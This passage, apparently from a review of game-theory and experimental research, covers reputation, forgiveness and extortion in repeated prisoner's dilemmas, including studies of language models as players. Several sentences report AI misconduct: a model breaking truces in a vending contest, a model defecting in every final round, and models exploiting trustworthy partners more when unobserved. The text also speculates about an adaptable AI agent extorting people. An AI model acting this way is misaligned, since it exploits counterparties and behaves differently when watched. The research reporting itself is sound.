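Some scholars doubt that past behaviour matters much in a crisis. Daryl Press studied what Nazi leaders said about their opponents in the 1930s and what American officials said about the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found no evidence that these leaders and officials predicted an opponent's next move from its record of backing down. They considered its military power and how much it cared about the issue. Jonathan Mercer argues for a psychological explanation. Leaders attribute an adversary's retreat to the circumstances, so they don't expect it to retreat next time, but when it stands firm, which they dislike, they attribute that to its character.

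Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reply that this research looked for reputation's effects in the wrong place. A state's past behaviour shapes what others believe about its interests. They may then say "Britain doesn't care about the islands" without mentioning how they came to think so. During a crisis they also concentrate on new information, such as troop movements. The past should therefore matter most when a state is deciding whether to start a crisis. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister cited Britain's conduct over Suez and Rhodesia as evidence that it would not fight. After the invasion, Argentine officials rarely mentioned this history.

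To test the argument, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used records of 2,332 military disputes between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and had that reputation fade over ten years in their measure. They then estimated how likely other states were to challenge it, allowing for power, distance, alliances and type of government.

| Comparison | Chance of facing a new challenge |
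|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, allowing for how many disputes the state had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |

The third row, which is relevant to the disagreement between Sechser and Cebul and colleagues, shows that states with no part in the original dispute also became more likely to challenge the one that yielded. A target therefore has some reason to worry about its reputation even when it trusts the challenger completely. The last row shows that past yielding matters most in similar disputes, and a change of leader made no clear difference.

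These are still correlations. A state may yield because of a weakness that the data don't capture, and that weakness may also attract the next challenger. The result held when the researchers compared each pair of states only with itself over time, which controls for lasting weaknesses but not recent ones.

The dispute also concerns a different reputation from the one in the survey. Press, Mercer, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo all ask whether others expect a state to fight when challenged, which is a question about r. A state that lets a challenge pass shows something close to leniency, whether from mercy or from weakness, and the figures suggest that this harms the state. They don't show whether a state gains more concessions if it keeps its promises to those who yield.

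Mercer argues that leaders explain welcome behaviour by circumstances and unwelcome behaviour by character. If so, they will credit a kept agreement to convenience and a broken one to bad faith, and a state would easily gain a reputation for treachery but hardly ever one for restraint. The survey can't settle this because every group read about China's past. With no baseline for comparison, the whole effect could have come from the broken deal.

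Research by Paul Huth and several co-authors comes closer to comparing restraint with harshness in real crises. They studied long-running rivalries and great powers' attempts to deter attacks, often on allies. States that had been conciliatory in an earlier crisis did worse when they next faced the same opponent, but in many of these studies so did states that had bullied it. The decision formula predicts this because backing down lowers r and bullying raises m. James Fearon has objected that the studies treated states with no previous crisis as if they had bargained well in one, which would exaggerate the apparent effects of both conciliation and bullying.

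## People playing against forgiving, extortionate and benevolent programs

A computer program can treat everyone it meets in exactly the same way, so researchers have used programs to compare forgiving and harsh policies directly. They fix a program's rule for when to cooperate, pay people to play against it, and record how often the people cooperate and how much the program earns. Most of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. People rarely hear anything about the program beforehand, so they have to judge it by its moves.

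### Tit-for-tat and the cost of mistakes

The best-known rule for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. After the first round, it shows restraint only towards a player who has just cooperated. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. *Evolutionary games on graphs* explains why nobody can exploit it for long. A player who defects gains once, but tit-for-tat then defects until that player cooperates again, and the player loses the gain in the round when that cooperation isn't returned.

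Mistakes cause tit-for-tat much more trouble. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and one defects by accident. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If players are as likely to cooperate by accident as to defect by accident, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, half taking turns and a quarter in mutual defection, for an average of 2.25. Making accidents rarer doesn't raise this average, because the pair also needs accidents to return to mutual cooperation.

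Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even a tiny error rate does this damage, and that a player can repair it with some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and it forgives a defection with probability q. The payoffs are T for defecting alone (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating alone (0). A partner who always cooperates earns R, so the highest safe value of q is the largest at which no other pattern of play earns the partner more than R.

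A partner who always defects gets T when the generous player forgives and P when it does not, for an average of qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than R when:

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

With the usual payoffs, the limit is 2/4, or one half.

A partner can also defect once and then return to cooperating. The defection gains T − R immediately. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which leaves the partner with S instead of R, so the expected cost is (1 − q)(R − S). The defection doesn't pay if this cost is at least T − R, which means:

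q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

This limit is 1 − 2/3, or one third. Defecting every other round repeats the same gamble, so it has the same limit. The generous player reacts only to the last move, so there are no other patterns to check, and the highest safe rate is the smaller of the two limits, one third. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) uses this figure when it describes the strategy as returning only two-thirds of defections.

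This is lower than the limit of nearly one half for an agent that sees its partner's move before replying. When both move at the same time, the generous player cannot anticipate a defection by a partner who has been cooperating.

Forgiving a third of defections is enough to stop the feuds. After an accidental defection between two generous players, cooperation resumes after an average of two retaliations. But a third is the limit on forgiveness only if the partner cares about the next round as much as this one. If the partner gives the next round a weight of d, the limit falls to about 0.26 at d = 0.9, 0.17 at d = 0.8 and zero at d = 2/3. The limit is therefore lower when the relationship may soon end.

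Forgiveness also lowers a program's score against a partner who always defects. Generous tit-for-tat then averages 0.67 a round, while the partner averages 2.33. Boerlijst and colleagues note that the strategy does poorly in a population of defectors and needs another strategy to establish cooperation first.

A variant called contrite tit-for-tat handles accidents without forgiving deliberate defections. It keeps track of each player's standing, which a player loses by defecting without provocation but not by retaliating. After defecting by accident, the contrite player cooperates and accepts one retaliation, and then both resume cooperating. This works only if the two agree about what happened. If one wrongly believes that the other has defected, they fall into the same kind of feud as ordinary tit-for-tat players.

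### The case for extortion

Tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of its partner, because it defects only after the partner has defected. Researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that such strategies exist. A player can choose its probabilities of cooperating so that the two players' long-run average scores keep a fixed relation, whatever the opponent does. An extortion strategy uses this to hold its own surplus over P at a chosen multiple, χ, of the opponent's surplus:

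extortioner's score − P = χ × (opponent's score − P)

When χ is 1, the split is fair, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that produces it. The table shows how often two programs from later experiments cooperate, depending on the previous round. The extortion program has a χ of 3. The generous program reverses the arrangement, so when scores fall below 3, its shortfall is three times its partner's.

| Previous round | Extortion program | Generous program |
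|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the program defected | 54% | 100% |
| Only the opponent defected | 0% | 18% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortion program cooperates in seven of every eleven rounds. The opponent gets 3 in each of those seven rounds and nothing in the other four, for an average of 1.91. The program gets 3 in each of the seven rounds and 5 in each of the other four, for an average of 3.73. Its surplus over 1 is therefore 2.73, three times the opponent's 0.91.

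If the opponent never cooperates, neither does the program, and both earn 1. Any mix of cooperation and defection earns the opponent less than the 1.91 it gets by always cooperating, so always cooperating is its best reply. In the terms of the decision formula, the program harms a compliant opponent in about 36% of rounds and a defiant one in all of them. That gap is wide enough to make compliance the better choice, even though the program often harms those who comply. When the opponent complies, the program also earns more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, which is the theoretical case for harshness.

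An extortionate program can take only so much, because its opponent must keep some reason to cooperate. The next table gives the best scores available at different multiples, calculated with Press and Dyson's formulas. The last two columns show what each side loses if the opponent refuses to cooperate at all.

| Multiple | Extortioner's best score | Opponent's best score | Opponent's loss from refusing | Extortioner's loss |
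|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 1.54 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 | 2.73 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 3.13 |

An opponent therefore sacrifices less to punish harsher extortion. At a multiple of 10, the opponent gives up only 0.31 a round to deny the extortioner 3.13.

Whether punishing an extortioner makes sense depends on what the opponent thinks the extortioner will do next. According to Press and Dyson, an opponent that simply adjusts its play to raise its own score ends up yielding. An opponent with a theory of mind recognises that the extortioner might change its strategy, so the game becomes an ultimatum, in which one side proposes an unfair division and the other may refuse it in the hope of a better offer. But refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and, as they put it,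 "gone to lunch".

Extortion also works badly between extortioners. When two of them meet, neither ever cooperates first, and both earn 1.

### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. The students sat in groups of six, behind opaque partitions, and each played 60 rounds against a program. They knew only that they had an opponent and would play many rounds. Many probably assumed that their opponent was one of the other five students in the room.

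The students received €10 for taking part, plus their winnings. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, each point was worth 10 cents, so mutual cooperation paid 30 cents a round. Two of the four programs appear in the table of probabilities above. The other two were milder versions, with a multiple of 1.5.

| Program | People who faced it | Program's average earnings per round |
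|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents |

The extortion programs earned more than the people they played, as the mathematics predicts. The generous programs earned less than the people they played, but over 18% more than the extortion programs did. People cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs and only 34% with the extortion programs. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, the cooperation rate rose from 53% to 76% with the generous programs, but only from 30% to 40% with the extortion programs, a rise that could have been chance. By the end, a third of the people playing extortion programs refused to cooperate at all, compared with one person in 30 playing generous programs.

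The financial incentive to cooperate was slightly greater under extortion, so it can't explain this difference. Someone who always cooperated with the strong extortion program would earn about 9 cents a round more than someone who never did, compared with about 8 cents more with the strong generous program.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment. When people cut their cooperation with the strong extortion program by ten percentage points, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Full cooperation would have earned them about 19 cents a round, but their total winnings work out to about 13 cents a round. More than half of all participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

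Hilbe and colleagues doubt that people simply needed more time to discover that cooperation paid, because the generous programs were just as complex and people learned to cooperate with them. But cooperation was harder to discover with the extortion programs. After mutual defection, an extortion program never cooperates, so a person who wants to end the deadlock has to cooperate and receive nothing for at least one round. The strong generous program cooperates after mutual defection about one time in three.

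The students could therefore have produced much of this result just by copying their opponent, without caring about fairness. They cooperated in 81% of rounds after their opponent had cooperated, but in only 22% after it had defected. A student who always copied the opponent would never have started cooperating with an extortion program.

The experiment also can't show which kind of restraint gave the generous programs their advantage. They never defected against someone who had just cooperated, and they sometimes forgave people who had defected. The extortion programs showed neither kind of restraint. A tit-for-tat program shows only the first kind, so including one would have helped to separate the two effects.

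### Five hundred rounds against a known program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that short games and ignorance of the opponent had both made extortion less successful. They recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University in China and used the strong extortion and strong generous programs from the German study. Some students played 60 rounds and others 500. Half knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the rest were told only that they had a fixed opponent. All had pen and paper to record each round and were paid in cash according to their scores.

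| What players knew | Rounds | Program with the higher score | Cooperation with extortion over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent was a program | 500 | Extortion | Rose |
| Opponent was a program | 60 | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| Nothing about its nature | 500 | Generous | Fell |
| Nothing about its nature | 60 | Generous | No clear trend |

Extortion outscored generosity only when people played the longer game and knew they faced a program. It then averaged 2.94 a round, compared with 2.26 for generosity. People cooperated about equally often with both programs, in 68% of rounds against extortion and 65% against generosity. Their cooperation with extortion rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the extortion program averaged 3.13, more than it would have scored from mutual cooperation. *Extortion outperforms generosity in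 iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, also reported that extortion won in long games.

The generous program averaged 2.3 points a round in this setting, about the same as the 2.4 it had averaged in Germany, while the extortion program's average rose from 1.9 to 2.9. The two groups of students also differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the result reversed because people gave in to extortion more, rather than because they took more advantage of generosity.

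Time alone can't explain this, since cooperation with extortionate programs fell over 500 rounds when people did not know what they were playing. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person, so they resent its unfairness less. Another explanation, based on Press and Dyson's argument about futile resistance, is that punishing a person may persuade them to be fairer, but punishing a fixed program only costs money. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the people who learned that their opponent was a machine also learned that its strategy was fixed.

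The reason people yield matters for an AI agent that can revise its demands. If they yield because they care less about fairness from machines, an adaptable agent could extort them as successfully as the fixed program did. If they yield because resistance is useless, they should resist an adaptable agent more than they resisted the fixed program, unless the agent can commit to its demands.

The successful program also gained at its opponents' expense. By the extortion rule, people facing it averaged about 1.65 a round, compared with about 2.75 for people facing the generous program. Wang and colleagues point out that people can escape such a strategy only if they can leave the game. Nobody in either experiment could leave or choose a different partner, so neither experiment measured how much business an extortioner might lose once its reputation spread.

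### When people extort each other

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people do try to extort one another, but succeed only where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other settings, their attempts made cooperation break down.

An advantage in power can help extortion succeed. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a treatment in which one player held a stronger position than the other. The 13 stronger players who behaved like extortioners earned an average of 27.1 cents a round, while the 16 who did not earned 22.1 cents. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents. The players chose their own behavior, though, so some may have turned to extortion because they had found a compliant partner.

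Rewards for beating the other side can also make extortion worthwhile. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less over 49 rounds than players who behaved generously. They earned more only with the €10 bonus that the experimenters added. Their partners tried to discipline them by defecting, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. The simulated vending market creates a similar incentive, since only the most profitable agent keeps running.

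### Anger and a reputation for toughness

Bargaining experiments provide some support for toughness. In 2011 Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch had people negotiate over several issues with computer agents that showed anger, happiness or no emotion, in text or through facial expressions. People conceded more to the angry agents than to the happy ones, even though they knew they were dealing with a computer.

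A known reputation for toughness can have the opposite effect. *Tough Guys Finish Last*, a 2002 paper by Catherine Tinsley, Kathleen O'Connor and Brandon Sullivan, describes experiments in which some negotiators learned beforehand that their counterpart had a reputation for claiming as much as possible. These negotiators became more guarded and shared less information, and their supposedly tough counterparts ended up with worse results.

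The decision formula can account for both findings. An angry reaction to an offer suggests that the agent is close to walking away, so holding out looks riskier and r rises. It need not raise m, since someone who concedes on price usually faces no further demand after signing. But in a negotiation over several issues, the best agreements often depend on each side revealing its priorities, and a ruthless counterpart can use that information. A reputation for ruthlessness therefore makes openness look dangerous, which raises m. This is only an interpretation, because neither set of experiments measured the two beliefs separately.

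### How people treat an AI that cooperates

An AI agent with a reputation for kindness runs a different risk, which is that people may exploit it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited online. Each person played a game once, with either another person or an AI agent, and earned $0.50 plus up to $2 depending on the result. The AI agents cooperated about as often as people had in the same position.

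Earlier studies had found that people cooperate less with machines. People may expect machines to be selfish, or they may expect them to cooperate and feel free to take advantage of it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked participants to predict the other player's choice.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Among second players whose partner had trusted them, 75% shared with a person but only 34% shared with an AI agent. Low expectations don't explain the difference, since 79% had predicted that a person would trust them and 83% had predicted that an AI agent would.

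The same pattern appeared in two games where both players chose at the same time. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI agent. In Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, the figures were 69% and 56%. These differences were smaller than in the Trust game, and the evidence for them was weaker.

A fourth game, the Stag Hunt, tested whether people simply wanted to beat a machine. A player who defected against a cooperative partner would earn more than that partner but less than by cooperating. People cooperated about as often with AI agents (80%) as with other people (86%). They therefore seem to have exploited AI agents to make money, not for the satisfaction of winning.

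In the last experiment, the other player took a risk that could bring it no extra money, and the participant then decided whether to return the kindness. 43% of participants returned it when the other player was a person, but only 22% did when it was an AI agent. Those who took advantage of an AI agent felt much less guilty than those who took advantage of a person.

The second player in the Trust game moved last, so neither a person nor an AI agent could respond to betrayal. The experiments therefore don't test an AI agent that rewards cooperation and punishes defection. They do suggest that an AI agent known to be unconditionally kind would do worse than a person with the same reputation. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicly promising benevolent AI could make it easier for people to exploit it. Ophelia Deroy, the study's senior author, makes the same point in LMU's *Humans are ready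 to take advantage of benevolent AI*, giving the example of drivers who never let self-driving cars join the traffic.

It may matter who loses when someone exploits an AI agent. In follow-up experiments, some participants learned that the agent earned money for the institution it represented. They still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, people cooperated more than before, but the researchers think this was partly due to general caution during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they ran these experiments.

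The effect also varies between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data. The table shows how many people cooperated.

| Decision | US, with a person | US, with an AI agent | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI agent |
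|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second player in the Trust game | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Neither of the Japanese differences was statistically significant, but the ten-point gap in the Trust game means that Japanese participants may still have exploited AI agents somewhat more than people. Across both games, the gap was clearly smaller in Japan than in the United States. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese participants who exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, while Americans who did so rated theirs at 0.7. An agent with the same record of kindness could therefore do much better with some groups of people than with others.

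In longer games, too, people respond differently once they know they are playing a machine. Karpus and colleagues cite experiments in which learning algorithms led people to cooperate over many rounds, but cooperation collapsed when people found out that their partner was a machine. In the Chinese experiment, by contrast, people were more willing to cooperate with an extortioner when they knew it was a machine. Both results would make sense if people feel less gratitude and less resentment toward machines than toward other people. They would then exploit a kind machine more readily than a kind person, and give in to a harsh machine more readily than to a harsh person. Nobody has yet tested both parts of this explanation in a single experiment.

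Experiments with language models suggest that the problem has persisted as machines have become more capable. In 2025 Fabian Dvorak and colleagues published an online experiment in which 3,552 people played several two-player games. When people knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions, they were less fair, trusting and cooperative, even though their choices still affected a real person. No such decline appeared when people were unsure whether they were dealing with ChatGPT or a person. A company that lets an AI agent negotiate for it may therefore receive less goodwill than its own staff would have, and disclosing the use of AI could be the cause.

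## How language models treat opponents with good and bad reputations

The students who played against extortionate and generous programs could judge them only by their moves. De Melo and colleagues put language models in the students' place and gave each model information about its opponent's character before the first move. The models then saw how their opponents actually played, so the experiment measures how much a reputation still affects a model's choices once it has evidence of its own.

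### Twenty rounds with a scripted opponent

The models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, which the researchers presented as an investment game. In each round, each player chose a green or a blue project. If both chose green, each got 5 points, and if both chose blue, each got 3. If they chose differently, the player who picked blue got 7 and the other got 2. Green meant cooperating and blue meant defecting, but the neutral names made a model less likely to cooperate just because the word sounded better. The instructions also promised tickets for a $30 lottery, a detail copied from an earlier experiment with people, although a model had nothing to gain from winning.

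The models read that their opponent was an anonymous participant from an online pool. It was really a script, and the researchers varied three things about it:

- **Reputation.** This supposedly came from a questionnaire. A player with a good reputation tended to seek the best result for both sides, and one with a bad reputation tended to look after itself. In a third version, nothing was known.
- **Strategy.** The script played either a generous or an extortionate strategy, of the same kinds that the students had faced.
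- **Facial expression.** After each round, the model saw a picture of the opponent's face. A friendly opponent showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after taking advantage of the model. A competitive one did the reverse, and a neutral one never changed expression.

This gave 18 combinations. Each of three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) played 39 games per combination, or 702 in total. Each of three newer models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2), which reason at length before answering, played ten games per combination, or 180 in total.

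In another version of the game, green had the higher payoff whatever the opponent did. The newer models always chose green, but the older ones chose it only about 60% of the time and still reacted to the opponent's reputation and moves, even though neither affected which choice was better. Some of the older models' response to reputation in the main game may therefore have been imitation of the opponent rather than a judgement about payoffs.

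### Conduct counted for more than reputation

The table shows the average cooperation rates of the three newer models. The figure for unknown reputations can be calculated from the others because each kind of reputation made up a third of the games.

| Opponent | Rounds in which the models cooperated |
|---|---|
| Generous strategy | 91.2% |
| Extortionate strategy | 17.7% |
| Good reputation | 61.9% |
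| Unknown reputation | about 60% |
| Bad reputation | 41.5% |

The models cooperated about 18 percentage points less with an opponent that had a bad reputation than with one that had none, but only about 2 points more with one that had a good reputation. The survey about the Senkaku Islands could not separate these two effects. The good reputation added little partly because the models already cooperated nearly all the time with a generous stranger. A good reputation might help more where counterparties expect the worst of a stranger.

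De Melo and colleagues compare the influence of strategy and reputation using partial eta squared, the share of the variation in cooperation that one factor explains after setting aside the effects of the others. For the newer models together, it was 0.844 for strategy, 0.252 for reputation and 0.003 for facial expression. Every factor gets a low figure when a player's choices vary a lot for no visible reason, so the last column below divides the variation due to strategy by the variation due to reputation. This ratio exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because variation grows with the square of a difference. The newer models' gap was 74 percentage points for strategy and 20 for reputation.

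| Player | Strategy | Reputation | Strategy's variation as a multiple of reputation's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 33 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 1.3 |
| People | 0.183 | 0.016 | 14 |

As with the students, much of the effect of an opponent's strategy could come from copying the opponent's last move. A tit-for-tat player, which does exactly that after cooperating in the first round, would cooperate in all 20 rounds against a generous opponent that starts by cooperating. It would cooperate in only about two of the 20 against an extortioner that starts by defecting and then follows the probabilities of the strong extortion program in the German experiment, because the pair soon gets stuck in mutual defection. The newer models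 cooperated in 91% and 18% of rounds, not far from tit-for-tat's 100% and roughly 10%.

De Melo and colleagues also looked for the simple rule that best matched each model's play. When the opponent's reputation was good or unknown, the newer models' play looked like tit-for-tat against extortioners and, with one exception, like unconditional cooperation against generous opponents.

A bad reputation changed how the games began. Against generous opponents with bad reputations, Claude 4.6 typically defected at the start and then switched to cooperation. In one such game, it took advantage of an opponent that cooperated, then described its second move as "an olive branch". The opponent lost a few points and then recovered. Against extortioners with bad reputations, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 mostly defected throughout. In a 20-round game, a change in the first round alone could lower average cooperation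 by at most 5 percentage points. A bad reputation lowered it by about 18, so it must also have affected later rounds.

The script's fixed strategy limits what we can conclude about extortion from these results. Claude 4.6 explained one retaliation as an incentive for the opponent to return to cooperating, but refusing could not change the script's strategy. An opponent that adapted might have made a better offer or punished the models for refusing. Nothing indicated to the models that the strategy was fixed, either. In the Chinese experiment, people gave in to extortion far more in long games when they knew they faced a program, and the models might have done the same if they had known.

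### Older models and people

For the older models, the paper reports a 33.4% cooperation rate both with opponents who had bad reputations and with extortioners. The figure fits bad reputations but can't be right for extortioners. Average cooperation was 54.6% with friendly expressions and 43.6% with competitive ones, with neutral ones in between, so the overall average was at most about 51%. Cooperation with generous opponents was 74.4%, which puts the true figure for extortioners between about 20% and 27%. These averages include the human data, so they don't describe the models alone.

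The older models differed from one another much more than the newer ones did. GPT-4o gave reputation almost as much weight as conduct. Against generous opponents, it cooperated in the last round in 98% of games if their reputation was good or unknown, but in only 19% if it was bad, even after 19 rounds of generous play. A reformed agent could hardly have repaired its reputation with GPT-4o within the game.

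Some openly available models show the same rigidity. De Melo and colleagues tested six of them, running five games per combination. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with an opponent that had a bad reputation, even when that opponent played generously. Llama 4 and Kimi-VL sometimes cooperated less with an opponent of good reputation than with an unknown one. An agent deciding whether to build a good reputation would therefore need to know which models its counterparties use.

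The human figures match those in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021), in which 711 people recruited online played the same game. People's choices varied much more than the models' did, so any factor could explain only a smaller share of the variation. But the ratio of strategy's effect to reputation's, 14 to one, falls within the range of the newer models. Like the models, people cooperated less with opponents who had bad reputations than with unknown opponents, and about as much with unknown opponents as with those who had good reputations.

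After the last of the 20 rounds, the human participants rated how cooperative their opponent was likely to be. A generous opponent that began with a bad reputation ended with a clearly good one only if it had shown friendly expressions. An extortioner that began with a good reputation could keep it by showing joy after mutual cooperation and regret each time it exploited the participant.

Friendly expressions made the newer models expect more cooperation but had no significant overall effect on what they chose. Claude 4.6 described one extortioner's regretful face as encouraging, but defected because the opponent had just defected.

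### The last round

Until the last round, an opponent could still reward or punish a model's choices. In round 20, it no longer could, and by defecting a model would gain 2 points if the opponent cooperated and 1 if it did not. The last round therefore tests the model's own restraint. The table shows how often each player cooperated in that round against a generous opponent.

| Player | Good reputation | Unknown reputation | Bad reputation |
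|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 87% | 67% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 98% | 19% |
| People | 57% | 53% | 47% |

The paper's text describes Gemini 3 as always cooperating when the opponent had a good reputation, but the detailed results show that it cooperated in 26 of 30 games. When the opponent had a bad reputation, facial expression also mattered. Gemini 3 cooperated in five of ten games with a friendly opponent and in none with a competitive one.

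GPT-5.2 defected even when it expected its opponent to cooperate, so it wasn't defending itself against betrayal. Before the last round, each model rated, from 0 to 1, how likely its opponent was to cooperate. GPT-5.2 gave opponents with good reputations and friendly expressions an average rating of 0.88, then defected in all ten games, as the standard theory recommends for a final round.

An opponent could hardly have predicted GPT-5.2's last-round behavior toward generous opponents from the earlier rounds. Across all games, Claude 4.6 cooperated in 56.7% of rounds and GPT-5.2 in 54.4%. The last round against generous opponents contributes 2.5 points to that comparison, enough to account for the whole 2.3-point gap. GPT-5.2 acted toward generous opponents like the opportunist in the theory of promises, which keeps its word only while it has future dealings to protect. A counterparty most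 needs to know whether an agent will keep its word without that incentive when surrender is a single irreversible act, because the first round is then also the last.

De Melo and colleagues point out that a player who knows which model it is facing could time its defection accordingly. Against GPT-5.2, it could defect in the last round to protect itself. Claude 4.6 would still cooperate in the last round, so the player could defect and expect to get 7 points. Unconditional restraint at the end therefore gives dishonest counterparties a reason to defect, even though it reassures honest ones.

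Claude 4.6's perfect record comes from games in which 2 points had no real value to it. The researchers didn't tell it to finish ahead of its opponent or warn it that losers would face shutdown. Claude Opus 5, a later model from the same developer, repeatedly broke truces in the vending contest. The difference may come from the model, the stakes or the instructions, and neither experiment separates their effects.

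Restraint can also fade gradually as the end of a game approaches. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro compete in simulated markets, and fitted an equation to their choices and written reasoning. In their equation, the weight an agent gives to the others' profits shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds left, and collapses as soon as an opponent takes more than its cooperative share. The researchers had told some agents how to cooperate and when to punish, so the pattern partly reflects those instructions.

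### A cooperative label and a record of restraint

A reputation for being "cooperative" differs from a reputation for sparing those who yield. From the questionnaire result, the models learned only that a player with the same powers as their own liked outcomes that were good for both. The models had nothing to surrender, and refusing to cooperate left them no weaker in the next round. Neither the label nor the generous strategy distinguished an opponent that holds back once others comply from one that is simply lenient. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a reputation for kindness between equals, which is only part of what a stronger agent making demands would need to know.

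A reputation based on past actions is closer to a record of restraint. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, gave small open models a stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, with a short history of the moves behind it. The score rose one point for each cooperation and fell one point for each defection. The models then played a single round, so they had only this record to judge the stranger by.

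Models trained to reason cooperated with high-scoring strangers 53 percentage points more often than with low-scoring ones. For ordinary instruction-following models, the gap was 37 points. Both gaps are much larger than the 20-point gap between good and bad reputations in the 20-round game. The models and the form of the reputation also differed, but the contrast would fit with models relying less on reputation as they gain direct experience with an opponent. A record may therefore matter most in a first meeting or in a decision to surrender that is made only once.

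Jung and colleagues also told the models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it would stay private. The reasoning models cooperated about 12 points more often when the choice was public. In private, they sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. The researchers suggest that models may exploit the most trustworthy partners when nobody will find out. The difference is small and could be chance, but it resembles the way Americans exploited AI agents they expected to cooperate.

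Some weak models behaved in ways that would reward a merciless opponent. Over 30 rounds, the instruction-following model Llama 3.1 cooperated more with extortionate programs than with generous ones, and it became more likely to cooperate after its opponent exploited it. The reasoning model Qwen3 cooperated 53 points more with generous programs than with extortionate ones. That gap grew to 80 points when the researchers added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Without the reminder, Qwen3 often calculated the payoff of a single round in its written reasoning and defected on that basis. A counterparty that considers only one round at a time gives an agent little reward for restraint, but a one-sentence change to the counterparty's instructions can alter that.

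*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that compares ways of sustaining cooperation between models, found that information about a partner's past worked significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. More detailed information worked slightly worse than less detailed information. In the reputation condition, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions. The models seem to have had difficulty predicting a partner's behavior from its record, which would weaken the effect of any reputation, good or bad.

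### After one side has cheated

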